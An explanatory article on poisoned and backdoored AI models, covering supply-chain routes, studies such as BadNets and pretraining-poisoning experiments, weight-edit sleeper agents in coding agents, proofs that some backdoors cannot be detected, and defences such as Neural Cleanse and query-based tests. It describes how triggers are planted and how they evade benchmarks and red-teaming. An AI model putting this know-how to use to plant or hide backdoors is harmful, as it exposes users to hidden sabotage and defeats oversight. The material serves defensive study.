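# Adversarial testing and adversarial training as defences against poisoned or compromised AI models

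## What is a poisoned AI model, and how does one reach its users?

An AI model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples. A model is poisoned if somebody has changed its training data or weights to make it misbehave. Often the change installs a backdoor, also called a trojan in older papers, which makes the model misbehave when a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input, and act normally otherwise. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a topic of conversation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose if a particular phrase appears.

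Few organisations train the models they use from scratch. Most depend on an AI supply chain, which is the data, base models, add-on weights, software and hosting that others supply for a finished model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, borrowed the term "supply chain" from manufacturing to describe how people find, download and retrain models made by strangers. Someone can tamper with what any supplier in the chain provides. Two defences against tampered models are adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs or conditions under which a model misbehaves, and adversarial training, which trains a model to behave correctly despite inputs or internal changes chosen to make it fail.

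### From web data to a product

A language model that ends up inside a company's coding assistant starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a corpus of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of it collected from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get documents into that corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two affordable ways to do this. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so a person who takes over an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Many datasets include Wikipedia through periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if editors soon revert it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter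 perhaps 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

Post-training comes next and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as sample conversations or worked tasks. This data is harder for outsiders to reach because developers usually curate it privately. However, developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route much less than that of web poisoning. Attackers can also use public web pages to poison the data when developers train agents on recordings of other agents working on the live web, since a hostile page can steer the recorded behaviour.

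The developer then uploads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to a public repository such as Hugging Face. This makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, inspect and retrain its parameters. An attacker can now poison the model without tampering with its original training data, by downloading the checkpoint, retraining or editing it, and offering the altered copy to others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies fine-tuned agent models on such hubs as possible carriers of trigger-activated behaviour, and includes software packages, prompt templates and datasets in the same supply chain.

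The company that builds the coding assistant downloads a checkpoint and may add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a base model for some task. The best-known type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Adapters can carry backdoors too, and a buyer who examines only the base model will miss them. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage check meant to catch such adapters before deployment.

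Ordinary malware can reach users by the same route as a poisoned model, because a model file can contain code that runs an attacker's program when the file is loaded. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem from model poisoning and recommends established software security practice and malware scanners as the first line of defence against it. These scanners look for malicious code, so they cannot detect poisoning that changes only the numbers in a model's weights. Adversarial testing examines how a model responds to inputs, so it would not detect a program that copies passwords while the file loads.

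### Backdoors, single-input attacks and general damage

The standard backdoor example comes from *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who outsources the training of an image classifier and accepts the returned model only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore needs a model that reaches the threshold on ordinary images but answers differently from an honestly trained model on any image that contains the trigger.

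Their first test used handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with one or a few bright pixels in a corner, and gave those copies false labels. In the version where each false label was one digit higher than the true one, the poisoned classifier mislabelled more than 99% of images with these pixels. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a model trained without the altered copies.

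The better-known test used American traffic signs. The researchers trained detectors to take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever a sticker about the size of a Post-it note appeared on it, and tried three sticker designs:

| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
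| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The middle column gives clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The right-hand column gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing much clean accuracy. Average accuracy can hide a drop on one type of sign. The bomb model recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the unpoisoned model. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

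They then did what an unsuspecting customer might do, and retrained the final layers of a poisoned American model on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a comparison model built from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. A strengthened version of the attack reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. So even in 2017 there was evidence that retraining on clean data, which nearly every customer does for other reasons, does not reliably remove a backdoor.

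The stop-sign backdoor is a targeted attack because it is meant to produce a chosen output on chosen inputs. Targeted poisoning can also aim at a single input without using a trigger, so nobody has to alter that input when the model is in use. The attacker picks one image in advance and plants training examples that lead the finished model to misclassify that image and, ideally, no others. PoisonFrog, which the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) classes as a targeted attack, does this with correctly labelled training images, so checking the labels reveals no mistake.

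Indiscriminate poisoning aims to degrade a model's performance in general. In an example from the early literature on spam filters, an attacker feeds the filter misleading training messages until it blocks legitimate mail. Operators tend to notice such attacks because accuracy on ordinary inputs falls. Backdoors and single-input attacks are harder to notice, and most defences in the research literature on hidden misbehaviour concern backdoors.

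### The idea behind adversarial training

Adversarial training began as a remedy for a different problem. An honestly trained image classifier can fail on an adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. The remedy is to generate such pictures during training and teach the model the right answer for them. Its usual mathematical form has one optimisation inside another:

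$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct answer, both drawn from the training data $D$. The model $f$ has weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The change to the input is $\delta$, and its size may not exceed the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

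Adversarial training alternates between an inner step and an outer step. The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the worst permitted change. For an image, this usually means nudging the pixels several times in whatever direction raises the loss, and trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct answer on the altered image. The process repeats over the whole dataset, with a new search each time, because the worst change for the earlier weights may be harmless against the current ones. With language models, the search may run over prompts or over the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Searching over activations is called latent adversarial training.

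Adversarial testing is roughly the inner step alone, run on a finished model without changing its weights. People can do the testing by trying out prompts, and algorithms can do it by optimising inputs. One such algorithmic method, trigger inversion, works back from a model to the trigger that activates its backdoor.

Adversarial training was built for altered inputs, but it can also help against a planted rule because the rule's trigger is itself an alteration. The trigger is unusually effective, since the same small patch or phrase turns right answers into wrong ones across many different inputs. A search for damaging changes therefore has a fair chance of finding it. If it does, the outer step trains the model to answer correctly with the trigger present, which weakens the link between the trigger and the wrong answer that the attacker relies on.

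The argument is weak because the trigger may fall outside the budget. A common budget for photographs lets each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A yellow sticker changes a few pixels by far more than that, so it lies outside the region the inner step searches. The search may also find some other weakness instead of the backdoor. In either case, the defender has trained the model against something other than the backdoor. Adversarial training suits single-input poisoning even less, because the input is unaltered and there is no perturbation to find. It could help there only by disrupting how the model learns from the poisoned examples.

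From the start, Gu and colleagues called adversarial examples bugs in models that nobody had tampered with, and expected backdoors to remain a threat even after those bugs were fixed. They reasoned that neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. A network that has learned to react to a yellow square is mechanically doing the same sort of thing as one that has learned to react to an octagon.

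### How few documents are enough

For some years, researchers expressed the attacker's task as the percentage of pretraining data that had to be poisoned, typically assuming 0.1%. This was somewhat reassuring, because for a model trained on 260 billion tokens it means 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a lot of text to slip into a web crawl unnoticed. Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a percentage is the right measure.

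The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a gauge of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a working backdoor.

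The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, producing rises of more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100. It was almost equally effective on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If this pattern holds for larger models, a growing corpus helps the attacker by providing more places to hide the same small number of documents.

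Gibberish is a narrow payload, and the team chose it partly because it can be measured during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They then checked whether the pattern held for two other behaviours. Working from saved stages of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

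Further training on clean text weakened the German-switching backdoor, but slowly. After at least 1,700 additional clean steps, the attack success rate had dropped from nearly 100% by amounts that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The team tested only three such mixtures, too few to identify a cause. In a separate run, with the poison placed close to the end of pretraining, the success rate declined roughly logarithmically, so each further reduction took longer than the one before. Just after poisoning in that run, the model sometimes also reacted to strings that resembled the trigger, but further clean training largely removed these reactions. A tester who tries approximate triggers would then be less likely to find the backdoor.

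It is less clear whether such a backdoor lasts until release. In a supplementary experiment by Souly and colleagues, the pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, but the team had not tried a realistic safety pipeline and left the question open. A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only that stage. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

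With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the finished agent contained the backdoor. The largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. The scoring favoured the attacker, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts.

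A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about half a million documents in this corpus. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. This backdoor was far weaker than the one that produced gibberish, even though it used ten times as many documents. The figure of 250 documents was measured for that one simple behaviour, before post-training, so it is a poor guide to how many documents a more useful attack would need. Even a 1.4% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger.

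### Research demonstrations and attacks on real users

Researchers poisoned their own models in all the work described so far, and also in two studies of agents that Microsoft published in November 2026. An agent can act by itself, whereas a person still has to act on the bad text that a poisoned chatbot produces.

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents and the part of the supply chain after pretraining. They found that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead such an agent to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on somebody else's machine, and to other malicious activity. Attackers who could never influence a pretraining corpus can therefore still do harm by uploading a dataset or model for others to build on.

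Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into one that delivers a short malicious payload. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. This removes most of the effort of tampering with a downloaded checkpoint, and it means a defender who inspects the training set will find no poisoned data. The Microsoft work also found that frontier AI agents could detect the threat by identifying anomalous edits in the weights.

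Microsoft had not seen Lazarus used in the wild, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026). That covers only one technique, and it is weak evidence of safety because a backdoor that works as intended gives its victims no sign until somebody uses the trigger.

Attackers have reached the software around the models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that in November 2026 two releases of agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building AI agents, carried a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service. The program ran as soon as Python started. Both releases were on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension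 and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) had analysed a code-editor add-on that used the name of Anthropic's coding tool and opened a lasting remote-login route into the user's computer. In these two cases, "poisoned" and "backdoor" have their older software meanings. The malicious part was code, so adversarial testing or training of the model would not have found or removed it.

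## Why can a poisoned model pass ordinary tests?

A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with agreed right answers. In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Both run the model on a sample of inputs and judge the outputs, so they can reveal a backdoor only if one of those inputs contains the trigger. Attackers choose triggers that ordinary samples almost never contain.

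*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. A language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned version, putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88% after the poisoning, so a buyer can't detect the phrase from that score.

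*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that, much like the customer in *BadNets*, has an outside company train its loan classifier. The bank spot-checks the classifier on a few held-back applications, but these checks miss errors on rare applications. A dishonest supplier could then charge applicants for a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

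### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the kind of traffic a model will face, and the model handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

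$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 tests this gives about 0.03%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 inputs like those tested.

The bound does not limit how often the model fails on triggered inputs. Suppose the attacker's phrase, which they can type whenever they like, occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion. A backdoor that works every time then raises the overall failure rate by one in a billion, far too little for the test to detect. The tester would need about 3 billion random prompts for a 95% chance of drawing the phrase even once.

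Red-teamers do better than random sampling on many problems because they write prompts they expect to cause trouble. That skill helps little when a backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary phrase, which looks no more suspicious than any other.

### Trying every possible trigger

Instead of sampling, a tester could try every trigger. Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tester who can run a million tests a second.

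| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 379 days |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 33,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 1.1 billion years |

A million tests a second is an optimistic assumption, since each test means running the model and judging its output. The assumed vocabulary is also fairly small. With 128,000 tokens, roughly the number in Meta's Llama 3 models, the three-token search would take about 66 years. The tester also has to try the trigger in the right setting. In the Peru example, someone who put "Quartz ledger:" in front of a question with a correct suggestion would see a correct answer and notice nothing wrong.

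These figures apply to a blind search for the exact trigger. Practical searches can be much faster, partly because inexact versions of a trigger often work.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

Listing possible trigger strings does not help if the trigger is a topic, because people can raise a topic in countless ways. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes backdoors triggered by particular tokens from those triggered by meaning. Its main example of a meaning-based backdoor is Virtual Prompt Injection, in which an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model produces the kind of output the attacker wants whenever a user raises a certain topic. A benchmark may well include a popular topic, but the tester then has to recognise a slightly slanted answer as sabotage, often on a question with no agreed right answer. A date can also be a trigger. If a backdoor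 becomes active in a future month, tests run today will miss it unless the tester gives the model a false date.

A trigger can also be spread over a conversation. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes chat models that misbehave only after several kinds of request have all appeared in the same conversation. Each kind alone gets a normal reply, so a tester who has found part of the trigger sees no sign of progress. If the tester can think of 1,000 kinds of request and the backdoor needs three of them, there are about 166 million combinations to try, and each one takes a whole conversation to test.

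*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) found that a backdoor whose trigger is split across several turns of a conversation works wherever those parts appear. Standard text defences that examine tokens one by one require too much computation as the input grows. The paper proposes a defence that acts while the model writes its reply and so needs no list of triggers. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to as low as 0.35%.

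The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concluded that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. It attributed this to the number of possible text inputs and to triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context.

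### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The obstacle described so far is the size of the search, which a better method might reduce. Theorists have also asked whether some backdoors would defeat every method. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, as existing methods show. A working detector therefore depends on assumptions about the attack, whether or not its designers state them.

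Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to reach a stronger conclusion in 2022. Their dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that lets its holder alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. The researchers call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one only by sending inputs and reading outputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

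They prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers assume such functions exist, and digital signatures depend on that assumption.

Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different outputs, including when the weights are available. Someone reading the weights might notice something odd in the network, but finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging a digital signature. Collecting other people's triggered inputs does not help in making new ones.

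The inner step of adversarial training is an efficient search too, so it would not find the trigger of such a backdoor.

The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient black-box test could tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this argument covers robust training methods that nobody has invented yet. A customer who wants a guarantee therefore needs something other than tests of the model's answers, such as proof that the supplier trained the model correctly.

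Even proof that a model was trained correctly may not rule out a backdoor. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, the 2022 paper describes backdoors that are undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the customer would have to verify those too. These results need stronger assumptions, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which newer encryption standards also assume.

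*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends a formal guarantee of this type to modern image classifiers, including transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the limit on the inspector's computing power. It shows that, for a certain class of deep networks, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that no amount of computation can reliably tell them apart. The class includes only networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Unusually, this paper's backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

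Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the backdoor in one of the 2022 white-box constructions was undetectable but gave the holder of its secret key no advantage. Anyone could efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder could.

### Defences that do not search for the trigger

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without checking for germs, and bases its method on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does clock arithmetic but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it to add the two results. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer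 makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which sums were faulty.

The same approach works on a possibly backdoored model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for several patterns, including answers close to a linear function or a polynomial. They assume only that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can easily check on random samples. In the basic linear case, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, whereas training a replacement would take more examples for every added feature. However, with 1,000 features, the suspect model's typical error must be no more than 1/20,000 of the error the user will accept in the final answer.

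An older remedy, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input. The 2022 paper showed that smoothing can neutralise backdoors that rely on small changes, provided the defender knows a limit on their size. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one. The 2024 method avoids this because it queries the model at random points from the whole range of inputs. Its weakness is that it assumes the correct answers are close to a polynomial, which nobody has shown for good replies to coding requests. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

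In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender the easier job of judging one particular input while the model is in use. They set this up as a game in which the attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

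With unlimited computing power, the defender can train fresh predictors on small samples of the model's own answers and let them vote on the suspicious input. Most of the small samples miss the altered region, so the vote tends to recover the original answer, and a disagreement with the model exposes the backdoor. The best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

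where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence works when the backdoor affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than $1/d$. For large neural networks $d$ is enormous, and the optimal strategy takes exponential time.

Efficient defence is possible for any type of function that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, it takes almost no extra computation when inputs are uniformly random. A rarely used rule has to sit on a long branch, so the defender follows the input down the tree and rejects it if the path is unusually long. For general circuits of moderate size, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled well enough to hide how they work.

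The main limitation of Christiano and colleagues' positive results is that they assume a random trigger. Real attackers choose their triggers, and the proofs do not extend to that case because the defender could then have no way to tell which function was the original. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the inputs but fixed the distribution of ordinary data. They too found that defence is possible for tasks of bounded VC dimension, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. For some more complex tasks, they constructed attacks whose inputs look like ordinary data and fool every defender with comparable resources.

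### Do the impossibility results cover ordinary data poisoning?

The undetectable backdoors above come from attackers who design the model's weights or control the random numbers used in training. Someone who slips documents into a training set has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their white-box standard, because it tends to leave statistical traces that known methods can detect.

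*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this suspicion. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs count as triggered. Successful training is therefore a method for learning the rule from examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

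Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the trigger depended on the number in one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models told triggered from untriggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones. On three published attacks, with triggers based on grammar, writing style and word statistics, defenders reached 80% to 88% accuracy, close to what the attackers achieved.

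The proof does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, or who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. A backdoor the proof does not cover may still be detectable, as the Lazarus edits are. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor enters the model by some route other than the labels of poisoned data.

For ordinary poisoning, the hard part is getting examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set, which in practice would have to come from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack. In one experiment, the defender had only the poisoned model and used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers. The backdoor activated only when all of its required strings appeared together. When it required one or two strings, the proposed triggers were as useful as true examples. When it required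 three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. When it required ten, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule even with 10,000 examples.

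## How can a tester find a trigger that nobody has disclosed?

A trigger has to work on many different inputs, so a tester can search for that property without knowing what the trigger looks like. In an image classifier, trigger inversion searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer for almost any picture. Such a patch is suspicious even if it doesn't match the attacker's.

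### The smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. The tester needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but no examples of the trigger. For example, suppose a classifier sorts road signs into 43 classes. If it has no backdoor, the tester has to alter a large part of each picture to make it classify every sign as a speed limit. If it has a backdoor that causes this error whenever a yellow sticker appears, the tester only has to alter an area the size of the sticker.

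The search describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Adding the candidate to an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each class $y_t$, the algorithm then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

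over the clean images $X$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ puts the altered image in class $y_t$. The second term adds up the mask values and so penalises large triggers, with $\lambda$ setting how much size counts. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the final trigger sends more than 99% of the images to the chosen class.

The inner step of adversarial training usually changes one image at a time, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that works on all the images, and doesn't limit how much any one pixel can change. It can therefore find a trigger, such as a sticker, that a fixed limit would exclude.

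Running the search for every class gives one mask size per class. Suppose a model with ten classes gives 12, 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65, 67 and 70. The median is 61.5. The smallest mask lies 49.5 away from it and the others between 0.5 and 8.5 away, and the median of these ten distances is 3.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is its distance from the median divided by the result:

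$$\frac{49.5}{1.4826 \times 3.5} \approx 9.5$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. It easily flags this class, and no other class here has an index above 1.7. Using the standard deviation instead would work less well because the outlier inflates it, so the same mask would be only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models, four of their own and two released by other researchers. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. They were often smaller than the attackers' triggers, because the search drops pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. In the two models from other researchers, the recovered trigger also appeared in a different part of the image, and its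 mask was less than a sixth the size of the original. The search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the one the attacker chose. That is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but someone who checked incoming photographs for the recovered pattern could miss the attacker's trigger.

The search takes longer when a model has more classes. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card. Abandoning unpromising classes early cut the total to 1.3 hours. For some larger models, a full search took up to 17 days.

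The test assumes that the attacker's trigger is small, that the same pattern works on every image, and that most classes are clean. If an attacker planted backdoors for most classes, most masks would be small and none would stand out.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In two of the six models, Neural Cleanse flagged clean classes along with the infected one (23 in the face recogniser and one in another). Wang and colleagues thought these classes were easier to attack than the rest, and later work found that such weaknesses are common.

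In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models from the internet that were trained in the ordinary way on clean data. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. A natural trigger is a fixed change to the input that reliably causes a chosen error although nobody planted it. In a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer on 93.82% of 50,000 test images. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Text classifiers have natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean model's verdict on 90% of them.

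Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. For example, if most pictures of one class happen to share a small detail, a model may learn to assign that class to any picture containing the detail.

Natural triggers cause false alarms because an outlier test measures only the size of a mask. If the smallest mask in the ten-class example measured 48 instead of 12, its index would be 2.6, and the test would flag a model that nobody had poisoned. Natural triggers can also hide a planted one by spreading out the mask sizes. With masks of 12, 14, 20, 25, 40, 62, 63, 65, 67 and 70, the index of the smallest falls to 1.5, and the poisoned model passes.

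Such an alarm is false if the tester wants to know whether a supplier cheated, because a natural trigger is no evidence of that. But for a carmaker worried about stickers on road signs, a natural trigger is as dangerous as a planted one, and an attacker can use it without tampering with the supply chain. A model that passes a backdoor scan may still have natural triggers, since existing scanners found at most 65 of them in the same 56 models.

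### A test that needs only queries

Customers who can send images to a model but cannot download it can't use its weights to reconstruct a trigger. For this case, Fares and Nandakumar proposed a test in *Attack To Defend* (2024) that uses adversarial examples as probes. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut from ordinary images to a wrong answer, and that small adversarial changes can exploit it even if they were designed without knowledge of the trigger. A poisoned model should therefore be easier to fool than a clean one.

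The tester trains a reference model on a small set of clean images, which in the experiments was 2% of the original training data. The next step is to compute adversarial examples against this reference model, raising the perturbation budget until nearly all of them fool it. The tester then sends the clean and altered images to the suspect model and compares its accuracy on the two sets:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

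A model that scores 95% on clean images has a sensitivity of 0.68 if it scores 30% on altered ones, and 0.42 if it scores 55%. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 separated poisoned from clean models on all their datasets.

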